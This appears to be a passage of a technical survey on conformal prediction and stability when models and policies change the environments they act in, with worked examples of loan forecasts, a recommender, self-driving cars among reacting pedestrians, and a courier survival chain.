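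For an episode of 20 steps with δ_a = 0.01, δ_p = 0.005 and δ_r = 0, the loss is at most 20 × 0.015 = 0.30, so a 90% guarantee falls to 60%. Multiplying the probabilities of a match, instead of adding the probabilities of a difference, raises this to 64%. With exact action weights, only δ_p contributes to the loss, and the guarantee is 80%. Without weights, calibrating at a higher level does not restore 90%, because even an interval with 99% coverage under π is guaranteed only 69% coverage under π′. To restore 90%, the operator has to make smaller updates or collect new episodes.

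If rewards are deterministic and one of them changes by any amount, δ_r is 1 and the bound is useless. It is better to leave such rewards out of the sum and widen the interval. If no reward changes by more than η, no return changes by more than η(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ), so it is enough to widen the interval by that amount at each end. With η = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and H = 20, that is about 0.09.

The bound is often very pessimistic because it counts every difference between two episodes, including those that hardly affect the return. In the recommender example, δ_a is 0.35 and the click probabilities change by 0.175, so the bound guarantees nothing after two steps. The actual coverage after 100 steps was 74%.

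### Intervals that are one update late

Coverage during retraining has an exact formula for the bank that forecasts its average loss with one number. Each loan is an episode whose return is the negative of its loss. After each deployment, the bank computes the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the returns, using unlimited data. It then retrains and applies that range to loans made under the new forecast. The table starts from a forecast of 0.

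| Slope L | a | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Update 4 | Update 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 89.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 87% | 82% | 73% | 55% | 26% |
| −1 | 1.5 | 56% | 56% | 56% | 56% | 56% |

With L = 0.5, the first update moves the average return by only 0.15 standard deviations, and later updates move it less. With L = 1.5, each update moves the average return 1.5 times as far as the last one. The first intervals look acceptable, so a bank that checked coverage only after the first update could miss the growing shifts. With L = −1, coverage depends on how far the forecast swings. With a = 0.3 instead of 1.5, coverage would stay at 88% forever.

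Small shifts reduce coverage more if the bank wants only a floor, a value that 90% of returns should exceed. With L = 0.5, the first update lowers the average return, and only 87% of returns exceed the floor.

Delayed thresholds also occur in language model training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal thresholds to decide when the model has produced enough answers to a question. It recomputes the thresholds with the current model after a set number of training steps, so between recalibrations they come from an earlier model. Its basic coverage theorem is for a fixed policy.

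The method needed 49% to 70% fewer answers than a fixed group size at the same accuracy. That result does not measure how much the delay reduces coverage. The questions and the answer-checking program also stay the same whatever the model does, so only the model changes.

### Environments that adjust gradually

Calibrating a frozen policy on fresh data works only once the environment has finished reacting to the policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) studies users who adapt over several deployments. After each deployment, the transitions and rewards depend on both the policy and the previous transitions and rewards.

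One constant limits how strongly the environment reacts to a change of policy. Another, the memory factor, limits how much of a difference between two earlier environments remains after one more deployment. If the memory factor is below 1 and the policy stays frozen, the environment converges to a limit that does not depend on where it started. Each deployment multiplies the remaining distance to that limit by at most the memory factor. With a factor of 0.8, at most 11% of the distance is left after 10 deployments and about 1% after 20.

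An operator can use this rate to decide how long to wait before calibrating. Suppose an episode has 20 steps and, after a policy update, the transition probabilities are 0.005 in total variation from where they will settle. By the horizon bound, an interval calibrated immediately could lose up to 10 percentage points of coverage. After 10 deployments, the possible loss falls to about 1 point if the drift in total variation shrinks at the same rate as the Euclidean distance that Rank and colleagues use. An operator without an estimate of the memory factor can compare the returns of successive deployments to check for drift, although a slow drift may be hard to distinguish from noise.

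Rank and colleagues analyse three ways of retraining. The first updates the policy after every deployment. The second, delayed repeated retraining, keeps each policy for k deployments and retrains on data from the last one. The required k is

ln(D/(δι))/ln(1/m),

where D is the largest change the environment can make in one deployment, δ is the desired distance from the stable policy, ι is the sensitivity to the policy and m is the memory factor. If D/(δι) is 100 and m is 0.8, k is 21.

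The same wait makes the last deployment suitable for calibration, but if the learner then updates the policy, the interval again describes the old one. An operator who needs valid intervals has to keep the policy for some time after calibrating, and has no reliable interval during the next wait.

The third method, mixed delayed repeated retraining, also waits but pools data from all k deployments, with more from the recent ones. In the main experiments k was 3, and about 30%, 33% and 37% of the data came from the oldest, middle and newest deployments. The experiments used a version of Mandal and colleagues' grid world, in which a second agent can override the learner's moves. The mixed method settled fastest, whether this agent adapted quickly or slowly.

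Pooling reduces noise in training but would be risky for calibration. In the slower setting, the second agent moved 15% of the remaining way to its new response at each deployment, so 61% of its adjustment was still left after three deployments. An interval built from the pooled returns would mostly reflect an environment that had not yet reacted.

The convergence theorems build on the results of Mandal and colleagues, so the doubt about whether a larger λ can always compensate for reacting transitions probably applies to them too. The gradual adjustment under a frozen policy follows directly from a memory factor below 1 and does not depend on those results.

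### Recent methods and the missing response

Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly treated changing policies and responding environments as separate problems. Gan and colleagues construct return intervals, but with fixed transition probabilities. *Conformal Policy Control* and *C-GRPO* let the policy change in an environment that does not react to it. Mahrous and Di Pietro and *Performative Risk Control* model a reaction, but for single predictions rather than multi-step episodes. None of this work gives a return interval with guaranteed coverage for a policy update that changes the environment.

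The closest approach is *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), which assumes a limit on how far other agents' paths can shift when the policy changes. Before each update, it adds this limit to its calibrated safety margin for those paths. The same idea would work for returns if the operator could limit how far an update moves them.

For the recommender, the update from θ = 0.3 to θ = 0.65 moves both ends of the correct interval up by about 5 clicks. If the operator had known only that the ends would move by at most 5 clicks in either direction, it could have widened the old interval from 46–62 to 41–67 clicks, which covers about 95% of the new policy's episodes. This limit has to account for how users react to a policy they have not yet seen, and the operator cannot determine that from the old policy's records alone.

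## A car planning among pedestrians who react to it

A self-driving car can predict where pedestrians will walk and keep a safety margin around the predicted positions. Suppose its engineers calibrate the margin on recorded trips, so that in 90% of trips a pedestrian stays within the margin of the prediction. The route planner then uses this margin to choose a new path. If the margin is smaller than the one used on the recorded trips, the car passes closer, and pedestrians step further aside than they did before. The prediction errors grow, and pedestrians no longer stay within the margin in 90% of trips. Calibrating again gives a larger margin, which changes the path again.

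The method in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* avoids this loss of coverage by enlarging each new margin before the car uses it.

### Enlarging the margin before each update

At the start of an episode, the car commits to a whole sequence of control inputs, its plan π. The pedestrian's predicted path stays fixed from one update to the next. The score of an episode is the greatest distance, at any time step, between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions. For a margin r, the planner finds the plan that minimizes its objective while staying at least d_min + r from the predicted positions, where d_min is the smallest safe distance. If the score is at most r, the car therefore stays at least d_min from the pedestrian.

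An update from plan π_j to plan π_{j+1} has three steps:

1. Drive n episodes with π_j and sort their scores.
2. Take a quantile q_j at a level slightly above 90%, to allow for an unlucky sample. With 1,000 episodes, the rule picks the 939th smallest score instead of the usual 901st. With 95% confidence, q_j then covers at least 90% of future episodes under π_j.
3. Choose a new margin that satisfies

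   r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + β‖π_{j+1} − π_j‖,

   and deploy the plan for that margin.

Here ‖π_{j+1} − π_j‖ is the largest change in the control input at any time step, and β limits how far a change of one unit can move the pedestrian's path.

The guarantee still holds after the update. If the same episode runs under the old and new plans, with the same starting positions and random disturbances, the pedestrian's two paths are never more than β‖π_{j+1} − π_j‖ apart, so the new score is at most r_{j+1} whenever the old score is at most q_j. The old score meets its limit with a probability of at least 90%, so the new score does too. This limit on the distance between paths applies to every possible new plan, so the engineers can use the calibration data to choose one. This method maintains coverage by widening the margin, whereas the horizon bound for return intervals keeps the interval unchanged and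 accepts lower coverage.

The inequality is circular because the new plan depends on the new margin. The planner can search for the smallest margin that works, replanning for each candidate. A cheaper solution uses a limit L_U on how much the plan changes per unit of margin. With κ = βL_U, it is enough that

r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + κ|r_{j+1} − r_j|.

For κ below 1, the smallest solution is

- (q_j + κr_j)/(1 + κ) if q_j ≤ r_j, so that the margin shrinks, and
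- (q_j − κr_j)/(1 − κ) if q_j > r_j, so that the margin grows.

In a simulation with quadcopters, κ was 0.6, the first margin was 8 metres and the first quantile was 1.31 metres. The next margin was 3.82 metres, which is 1.31 plus 0.6 times the 4.18-metre reduction from the first margin.

The guarantee holds for one update at a time. Each update has its own chance δ of an unlucky calibration sample, and over 20 updates these chances can add up to 20δ. With δ = 5%, that total is 100%, so there is no guarantee for the whole sequence. Setting δ to 0.25% gives 95% confidence in all 20 updates and requires only a small change, using the 955th score instead of the 939th.

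Even then, one trip in ten may leave the margin, which is far too many for a real car. Reducing that to one in a thousand takes about 1.5 million episodes after every update under the method's rule for choosing the quantile. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the approach to teams of robots and chooses the quantile from the exact binomial distribution, so about 3,000 episodes are enough.

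### How the margin and the plan settle

Let T(r) be the true 90% quantile of the scores when the car uses margin r. The margin settles at a value r* with T(r*) = r*, the same kind of fixed point as the bank's reserve that loan officers use up. The limits β and L_U imply that T changes by at most κ per unit of margin. Let e_j be the distance from r_j to r*, and η_j the error of q_j as an estimate of T(r_j). The convergence theorem shows that

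e_{j+1} ≤ (2κ/(1 − κ)) e_j + |η_j|/(1 − κ).

If κ is below ⅓, the factor in front of e_j is below 1, so the margin converges as the calibration samples grow. The plan also converges, because it is at most L_U e_j away from its final version. The planner's cost converges too if it changes smoothly with the margin.

The condition κ < ⅓ is stricter than necessary. Suppose the quantiles are exact and the margin is a distance e above r*. Then T(r_j) is at most κe above r*, and the first formula puts the next margin between 0 and 2κe/(1 + κ) above r*. Since 2κ/(1 + κ) is below 1 for every κ below 1, the distance to r* shrinks with each update. A margin that starts below r* jumps to r* or higher in one update and then comes down in the same way. This may be why the quadcopter margins settled even though κ was 0.6.

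### A simulated pedestrian

In the car–pedestrian simulation, the pedestrian walks at a speed of 0.5, and the car pushes them away at a speed of 1/(s² + 1) when it is s units away. The predictor does not model the push. An episode has 50 time steps of length 0.1, and d_min is 0.8. The simulation used a 90% target and 1,000 episodes per update, and started from the largest allowed margin.

With the enlarged margins, coverage stayed at the target while the margin fell to about 0.78 and the planner's cost fell with it. Plain recalibration, which sets r_{j+1} = q_j, had almost no coverage in the early updates and recovered only after the margin had stabilized. A margin of about 0.54, calibrated on a pedestrian who did not react, also had almost no coverage. A pedestrian who leaves the margin is not necessarily in danger, since the simulated car pushes people away from it. The simulation doesn't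 include pedestrians who step out in front of the car because they know it usually brakes.

Finding β is the weak point. The theoretical formula multiplies growth factors over all time steps, which gives about 190 for this simulation if the car and the pedestrian stay at least 0.8 apart. That value would allow a change of 0.1 in the car's speed to move the pedestrian 19 units, but the push can't move anyone more than 5 units from the predicted path. If the two can get arbitrarily close, no finite β exists, because the direction of the push flips when the car passes through the pedestrian's position. With κ = 190, each cut would close only 1/191 of the gap between the margin and the measured quantile.

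The researchers therefore suggest estimating both limits from data. Engineers would run the planner with a grid of margins, record how far the paths move, and use the steepest slope they find. This adds the chance of a wrong estimate to δ. It also requires driving with the small margins whose safety is in question, among real pedestrians or simulated ones who react realistically.

In the quadcopter simulation, the learner flew among five others that had learned to avoid collisions. The margin fell from 8 metres to about 1, coverage stayed above 90%, and a measure of progress towards the goal rose from 1.6 to 2.68. No method caused collisions, not even plain recalibration, so the test is weak evidence that the enlargement matters for safety. The margin was the largest of five quantiles, one per aircraft. Each quantile covers its own aircraft in 90% of episodes, but this guarantees only 50%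 coverage for all five at once. Calibrating on the largest of the five errors in each episode would have raised that guarantee to 90%.

### Recalibrating until the margin stops changing

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, aim for valid margins at the fixed point and accept invalid ones on the way. In their simulations, two or three vehicles start on a circle and have to reach goals roughly on the opposite side. Each vehicle replans continually, using a neural network's predictions of the others' next ten steps. The procedure starts with margins of zero and repeats four steps:

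1. Deploy the current margins and collect a batch of trajectories, 250 in the experiments.
2. For each of the ten prediction steps, score a trajectory by its largest error and take the conformal quantile.
3. Move each margin a fraction γ of the way towards its new quantile. The main experiments use γ = 0.8 or 0.9.
4. Stop when the margins change by less than a set tolerance.

The theorem treats one round as a map from one distribution of trajectories to the next. It assumes that the distribution moves by at most L_MPC in Wasserstein distance per unit change in the margin, and that the quantile moves by at most L_CP per unit of that distance. If L_MPC · L_CP is below 1, the map is a contraction, and the rounds converge to a unique fixed point by the Banach fixed-point theorem, which Perdomo and colleagues also use. Margins calibrated at the fixed point have their stated coverage. The proof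 assumes unlimited data and does not guarantee coverage in earlier rounds.

Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions, but this is false for the Wasserstein distance they use. Suppose the error is 0 in 90% of episodes and 1 in the rest, so the 90% quantile is 0. If one episode in a thousand changes from 0 to 1, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.001, but the quantile jumps to 1. The bound can still hold for the distributions a particular planner produces, for example if all errors shift together. Limiting how far each path can move, as β does, avoids the problem because no quantile can then move further than the paths do.

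The table shows results for 200 test runs. A miss means a vehicle left its prediction set, and a success means the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Vehicles and target | Method | Collisions | Misses | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, at most 15% misses | No margin | 43.0% | – | 57.0% |
| | One calibration | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| | Repeated calibration | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
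| | Repeated, with predictor retrained | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% |
| Three, at most 10% misses | No margin | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| | One calibration | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| | Repeated calibration | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| | Repeated, with predictor retrained | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

Calibrating once gave margins that were too wide for two vehicles, sometimes causing deadlock, and far too narrow for three. In the three-vehicle test, every vehicle used margins, so they all changed their behaviour at once.

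Coverage during the rounds was poor. With three vehicles and retraining, the share of misses was 71%, 27%, 12% and 7% in the four rounds, so only the last round met the target. Without retraining, the procedure met its stopping rule after four rounds, but the margins began to change again when the researchers let it continue. Binny and Dixit conclude that this fixed point is unstable. A contraction can't have an unstable fixed point, so either the theorem's condition fails here or the noise from 250 trajectories keeps moving the margins. The procedure may have met its stopping rule only because the margins had temporarily stopped changing much.

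### If the limit is wrong

The two methods are equivalent when a margin shrinks. The formula (q_j + κr_j)/(1 + κ) then moves the margin a fraction 1/(1 + κ) of the way to the new quantile, which is smoothing with γ = 1/(1 + κ). A γ of 0.8 corresponds to κ = 0.25, and a γ of 0.9 to κ ≈ 0.11. When a margin has to grow, smoothing stops short of the measured quantile, while the enlargement rule goes past it. Binny and Dixit start from a margin of zero, so their first update increases it.

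Suppose people step further aside when the car passes closer, so that the 90% quantile of a pedestrian's deviation is 1.5 − 0.5r when the car keeps a margin of r. The correct κ is then 0.5, and a margin has its stated coverage exactly when it is at least 1. The table gives the margins with unlimited data.

| Rule | Start | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Update 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recalibration | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
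| Enlargement, κ = 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Enlargement, κ = 0.8 | 3 | 1.33 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.002 |
| Enlargement, κ = 0.2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.44 | 0.89 | 1.10 |
| Smoothing, γ = 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 1.008 | 0.998 |

As with the guard in *Performative Risk Control*, setting κ too large only slows the updates, but if κ is too small, there is no warning before the first update puts the car too close to pedestrians. If the true response is so strong that κ is 1 or more, the rule can still shrink a margin safely, but it can't enlarge one that is too small, because each increase could add at least as much error as it covers.

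If pedestrians respond more strongly than the theorem allows, the margins in Binny and Dixit's procedure could swing or grow instead of settling. An engineer who has no credible value for β can still use the procedure, because it doesn't need a numerical limit. That engineer should run the rounds in simulation, because no round before the last has a guarantee.

Both methods also assume, like the basic framework, that the distribution map does not change, so neither covers pedestrians who learn over months that this car gives way.

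### Feedback controllers and robot teams

A real car steers in response to what it sees instead of committing to a plan. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues extend the enlargement rule to such feedback controllers by measuring the change in the control law over all the states the system can reach. In their example of a controller that makes a system unsafe, the calibrated error bound of about 1.34 holds in 90% of calibration episodes but in none after the controller starts using it. Their theoretical limit on the response again grows exponentially with episode length.

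Cherenson and Panagou treat a whole mission as one data point, because robots in the same mission affect each other's errors. If at least four of five robots must stay within their margins, the score of a mission is the fourth smallest of the five errors. Each class of robot has its own margin, and an update must satisfy the enlargement inequality for all classes together. If no margins satisfy it, the robots return to their initial, cautious ones. This fallback depends on the initial margins being valid, which the theory assumes at every update. The single-car method has no fallback and guarantees safety only if the planner can find a path.

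Other recent work drops the limit on the pedestrians' response. *Learning When to Adapt* (2026) estimates from recent interactions how strongly pedestrians react to a robot, and uses the estimate to adjust a fixed, cautious base policy. *CoCoNav* (2026) corrects the margin during navigation based on the latest observed errors, and bounds the long-run share of misses instead of the coverage after each update.

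## An environment that punishes whatever policy is deployed

The methods for the self-driving car need a limit on how far pedestrians move when the car's plan changes slightly. Some reactions have no such limit because people act only when a prediction crosses a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools, where students get extra help if their predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the graduation rate jumps at that cutoff. Such a jump can leave a system without a stable point, as in the earlier navigation example.

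### A forecast that defeats itself

Suppose a bank forecasts how far its loan losses will be above or below budget, and loan officers react only to the sign of the forecast θ. If θ is below 0, they relax lending standards and losses average 1 above budget. Otherwise they tighten standards and losses average 1 below budget. Under squared loss, a stable forecast has to equal the average outcome it causes. That average is always +1 or −1, but a forecast of +1 causes −1 and a forecast of −1 causes +1, so no forecast is stable.

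Retraining makes the forecast alternate between +1 and −1 forever. If the bank moves only a tenth of the way to each new fit, the forecasts eventually alternate between about 0.053 and −0.053. A penalty on large forecasts, the kind of regularization that can make retraining settle on a single policy, also makes the swings smaller without stopping them. The performatively optimal forecast is 0, which misses by 1, less than any other forecast. But a forecast of 0 causes losses of −1, so refitting moves away from it.

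The bank can do better by choosing at random. Suppose that before each period it tosses a fair coin and announces either d or −d, where d is a small positive number, and officers react to the number announced. This is a *mixture* of two models. Its stability gap compares two quantities:

- Whichever forecast the bank announces, the average loss has the opposite sign and is 1 + d away. The expected squared error is (1 + d)², plus the variance of the losses.
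- In the pooled data, half of the losses average −1 and half average +1. The best single forecast for these data is 0, with an expected squared error of 1 plus the same variance.

The difference is 2d + d². With d = 0.01, no single forecast would have beaten the mixture by more than 0.0201 on the data that the mixture caused. The bank can make the gap as small as it likes by shrinking d, but it can't make the gap zero. At d = 0 the two forecasts are the same, so losses always average −1 and the best forecast for the data is −1.

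A stable mixture can predict badly, and this one misses by slightly more than 1 every time. It is stable only when the bank refits on the pooled data. If the bank refitted using only the periods in which it announced d, it would still move to −1.

### Stable mixtures from online learning

For convex losses, a stable mixture exists however people react. The proof uses *online learning*, in which a learner picks a model in each round and an adversary who knows the model then picks the data. The learner's *regret* after T rounds is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. The regret of a *no-regret* algorithm grows more slowly than T, whatever the adversary does.

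The theorem in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* states that if a deployer runs such an algorithm for T rounds and then draws at random from the T models it deployed, the stability gap is at most regret/T. The proof has three steps:

1. The mixture's gap against any fixed challenger θ′ is the average, over the T rounds, of the difference in expected loss between the deployed model and θ′ on the data that the deployed model causes.
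2. In each round, the new case is a fresh draw from D(θₜ), so the observed difference equals the expected difference on average. Over many rounds, the errors largely cancel.
3. The sum of the observed differences is at most the regret, by definition.

None of these steps limits how D(θ) changes with θ, because no-regret algorithms allow for data chosen in response to the model. For convex losses, gradient descent with step sizes that shrink like 1/√t has an average regret of at most 1.5GW/√T, where G is the largest gradient and W is the width of the parameter range.

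Strongly convex losses allow a faster rate, of order (ln T)/T, which refitting on all the data so far achieves. In the bank example without noise, starting from 0, this gives the forecasts 0, −1, 0, −⅓, 0, −⅕ and so on. The mixture of the first 10 forecasts has a gap of 0.48, which falls to 0.071 for the first 100 and 0.0094 for the first 1,000. The proof of the faster rate averages over possible runs, and the guarantee for a single run still contains a term of order 1/√T.

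*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives another proof that approximately stable mixtures exist. If a challenger names a model θ′ first, the deployer can deploy θ′ too, which leaves a gap of zero. When the loss is convex, the minimax theorem lets the deployer choose first instead, so a single mixture does almost as well as every challenger.

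The guarantee can fail if the loss isn't convex. Suppose that forecasts lie between 0 and 1, the outcome z always equals the deployed forecast, and a forecast θ has loss 1 − (z − θ)², which falls as θ gets further from z. Every deployed model then has a loss of 1, but against any mixture of models, either always forecasting 0 or always forecasting 1 has an average loss of at most ¾. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are generally not convex in their parameters.

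Farina and Perdomo's algorithm also needs fewer deployments. It uses each one to rule out part of the parameter range, then calculates the mixture's weights from the models it has tried. With d parameters, it reaches a gap of δ after d·log(1/δ) deployments, ignoring smaller factors. With one parameter, it amounts to bisection. In the bank example, it deploys eight forecasts (0, −½, −¼ and so on down to −1/128), and an even mixture of 0 and −1/128 has a gap of 0.008. Refitting on all past data takes more than 900 deployments to get the gap below 0.01.

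The no-regret theorem also applies when people remember earlier models, but its guarantee is weaker. It guarantees that the sequence of deployed models did about as well as any fixed model on the data that arrived. Deploying the same models again in random order could produce different data.

### Why a single stable model can be hard to find

A single stable model exists for convex losses if the response is continuous and the parameters lie in a bounded range, but finding it may be impractical. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that the task is PPAD-complete when the contraction factor ρ is even slightly above 1.

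PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Its defining problem concerns a huge network of points joined by one-way arrows. Each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the network consists of separate paths and loops. The task is to find the end of a path, given the start of one. An end must exist, and a short program computes the neighbours of any point, but following the path can take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class and an efficient solution to it would give an efficient solution to every other problem in the class. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a game is also PPAD-complete. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem, and most researchers believe that none exists, though nobody has proved this.

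The proof reduces a hard fixed-point problem to finding a stable point. Let T be a function whose fixed points are hard to find, even approximately. Suppose people react to a model x so that the best refit is (1 − λ)x + λT(x), which moves x only a small fraction λ of the way to T(x). Then ρ is at most 1 plus a multiple of λ. If refitting moves x by no more than δ, x is within δ/λ of T(x). A very accurate stable point is therefore an approximate fixed point of T, so it is also hard to find.

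In the sharpest version, each parameter lies between 0 and 1, the loss is half the squared distance between model and outcome, and the outcome is a linear function of the parameters plus a constant. Finding a point that is stable to within δ is hard even if ρ is at most 1 + δ/0.0147, which is about 1.07 for δ = 0.001. Without the limits on the parameters, the deployer could solve a system of linear equations. The hard part is working out which parameters end up at a limit, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

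Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a lower bound that doesn't depend on unproved assumptions about PPAD. For general continuous responses, a deployer who learns only by deploying models and seeing the refits may need a number of deployments that is exponential in the number of parameters. Both results concern the worst case. A bank with a one-number forecast, for example, can find its stable point by bisection.

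| Response to the model | Single stable model | Stable mixture, convex loss |
|---|---|---|
| ρ below 1 | Retraining finds it | Efficient |
| ρ equal to 1 | Efficient algorithms find it, though retraining may alternate | Efficient |
| ρ above 1 by a multiple of δ | Exists, but finding it to within δ is PPAD-complete | Efficient |
| The response jumps | May not exist | Efficient |

The two results are compatible because only a mixture's average performance on pooled data matters, so none of its members has to be stable. If ρ is at most 1 and the loss is strongly convex, averaging the models in the mixture that Farina and Perdomo's algorithm produces gives a stable model. If ρ is above 1, averaging must fail in some cases, since otherwise it would solve every problem in PPAD efficiently.

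### Local and global stability of policies

In reinforcement learning, a mixture draws one policy for each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. In a September 2026 preprint, Mandal asks whether mixtures remove the need for sensitivity assumptions there too, and the answer depends on the definition of stability.

A mixture is *globally stable* if no single policy π′ would have had a higher expected return, averaged over the environments that the mixture's policies produce. In the environment produced by π, the advantage of π′ over π is

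1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d′(s) Σₐ [π′(a | s) − π(a | s)] Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, and d′(s) is the share of discounted time that π′ spends in s. *Local stability* replaces d′(s) with d(s), the share of time that π itself spends there. For a single policy, this is the condition that no small change improves the return to first order. States that the deployed policy never visits don't count.

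Mandal separates the two definitions with a *survival chain*, which is like a courier's route through several checkpoints, each with two gates. A guard who knows the courier's policy closes either gate 1 at every checkpoint or gate 2 at every checkpoint, whichever makes the courier less likely to get through. After the last checkpoint, the courier earns 1 per step forever. With two checkpoints, γ = 0.9 and closed gates that always stop the courier, the discounted return for getting through is 8.1.

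No mixture is close to globally stable in this environment:

1. A courier who picks gates at random gets through both checkpoints a quarter of the time. The guard's choice ensures that no policy does better, so no mixture has an expected return above 2.025.
2. Consider two challengers, "always gate 1" and "always gate 2". Whichever gate the guard has closed, exactly one of them gets through, so their average return is 4.05.
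3. At least one of them therefore beats the mixture by 2.025 or more.

If the courier adopted the winning challenger, the guard would close its gate and the return would be 0, but the definition of stability doesn't include this reaction.

Suppose we mix two policies evenly, one that picks gate 1 with probability 0.51 at each checkpoint and one that picks it with probability 0.49. The guard closes each gate half the time, so changing the choice at one checkpoint while keeping the rest of the policy gains almost nothing. The local gap is 0.08, but the global gap is 2.1. With probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, the local gap falls to 0.008.

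A policy can also be exactly locally stable and have a return of 0. If the courier always picks gate 2, the guard closes it and the courier gets nothing. Switching gates at the first checkpoint doesn't help, because the courier then meets a closed gate at the second. The second checkpoint has no weight because the courier never reaches it under the current policy, so the local gap is exactly zero. This exact solution depends on a closed gate always stopping the courier. In Mandal's general version, a closed gate may stop the courier only some of the time, and the proof then shows that the local gap can be made arbitrarily small.

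The minimax argument fails here because returns multiply over steps. With a convex loss, the average of two challengers does at least as well as they do on average. Here, the two constant challengers get through half the time on average, but a policy that blends them at each checkpoint gets through only a quarter of the time. With a single checkpoint, returns don't multiply, and the two kinds of stability coincide. Mandal credits the AI model Fable 5 with generating the chain.

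### Reaching local stability in any environment

Mandal's algorithm for local stability is a version of Hedge, a standard no-regret method. After deploying πₜ, the learner updates the probability of each action in each state:

πₜ₊₁(a | s) ∝ πₜ(a | s) · exp(η wₜ(s) Qₜ(s, a)),

where η is a step size and wₜ(s) is the share of time that πₜ spent in state s. Actions with higher returns become more likely, and the policy changes most in the states it visits often. Added over the states, the regret of these updates is the quantity that local stability measures. For any environment, however abruptly it reacts, the mixture of the first T policies has a local gap of at most

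1/(1 − γ)² × √(S ln A/(2T)),

with S states and A actions. With ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9, getting the gap down to 1, a tenth of the largest possible return, takes about 69,000 deployments by this bound. The resulting mixture contains as many policies as there were deployments. Mandal lists finding a smaller mixture as an open problem.

The finite-data version also assumes that the learner can start an episode from any state and action it chooses. A simulator allows that, but the operator of a car on a public road can't place it in an arbitrary traffic situation.

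### What global stability requires

For global stability, Mandal assumes a *bounded transition range*. There must be fixed transition probabilities P̄ such that, for every policy π, state s and action a,

Σ over s′ of |P_π(s′ | s, a) − P̄(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε_P.

The environment may react as abruptly as it likes within this range, and rewards may change in any way. For example, if the policy affects what happens in at most one step in 200, ε_P is at most 0.01, even if those reactions are sudden. Hedge without the weights wₜ(s) then reaches a global gap of at most

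1/(1 − γ)² × √(ln A/(2T)) + γε_P/(1 − γ)³.

As T grows, the first term vanishes but the second remains. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, the second term is 9. No return can exceed 10, so the guarantee is almost vacuous. If only the rewards react to the policy, ε_P is 0 and the second term disappears.

Most of that floor comes from the proof. A more direct argument, which is not in the preprint, reduces it by a factor of 1 − γ:

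1. Hedge's guarantee holds in every state, so it also holds on average over the states that a challenger would visit under P̄.
2. That average would be the challenger's advantage under P̄, except that the learner's Q-values come from the real transitions. The difference moves at most ε_P/2 of the probability at each step, between states whose values differ by at most 1/(1 − γ). Over the whole episode, it costs at most γε_P/(2(1 − γ)²).
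3. Moving the challenger from P̄ to the real environment costs at most the same amount again.

The total is γε_P/(1 − γ)², or 0.9 in the example. This smaller floor is still large for long horizons, reaching 99 out of a possible 100 when γ = 0.99.

Mandal's lower bound is γε_P/(8(1 − γ)), or about 0.011 in the example. It comes from an environment with one decision among K actions. Every action succeeds half the time except a hidden one. The hidden action succeeds slightly more than half the time if the policy picks it less than half the time, and slightly less than half the time otherwise. A learner can't identify the hidden action from a limited number of episodes.

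The preprint describes the floor as unavoidable, but the theorem applies only to learners with at most K/(24ε_P²) episodes, which is about 8,300 for K = 20. With more data, a learner could identify the hidden action. It could then mix evenly between a policy that picks that action exactly half the time and one that picks it slightly less often, and its gap would be close to zero. The theorem's bound therefore depends on the learner having limited data, while the floor in the upper bound remains however much data the learner has.

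The survival chain gives a permanent limit. With 19 checkpoints and a closed gate that stops the courier 1% of the time, ε_P is 0.01, and every mixture has a global gap of at least 0.005. For γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, the smallest gap that a learner with unlimited data can guarantee is therefore between 0.005 and 0.9. Nobody has shown where in that range it lies.

It is also unknown whether one algorithm can reach both kinds of stability. Mandal's guarantee of local stability requires the visit weights, while the guarantee of global stability requires Hedge without those weights. An operator has to choose between the two algorithms before knowing how strongly the transitions react, although neither algorithm needs ε_P as an input.

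## Coverage claims that need no stable point

A stable mixture of policies does well on average, but a passenger still needs an interval for one trip. Some feedback loops have no stable policy to calibrate, as when a bank's forecasts alternate forever between two values. Operators can still claim coverage in these cases, but only on average over random draws or over time.

### Coverage over a mixture

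Suppose an operator fixes a list of policies and a probability for each. Before each episode, the operator draws one policy at random using these probabilities, and the environment responds to it. If policy i has probability wᵢ and its returns have distribution Pᵢ, every episode's return has the distribution Σ wᵢPᵢ. If the episodes are also independent, their returns are exchangeable, so split conformal calibration on past episodes covers the next return with probability at least 1 − α. This result applies the standard conformal argument directly and is not a published theorem about performative environments.

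The argument holds however abruptly the environment responds, as long as the response does not outlast the episode. If pedestrians remember yesterday's policy, today's return depends on yesterday's draw, and the episodes are no longer exchangeable.

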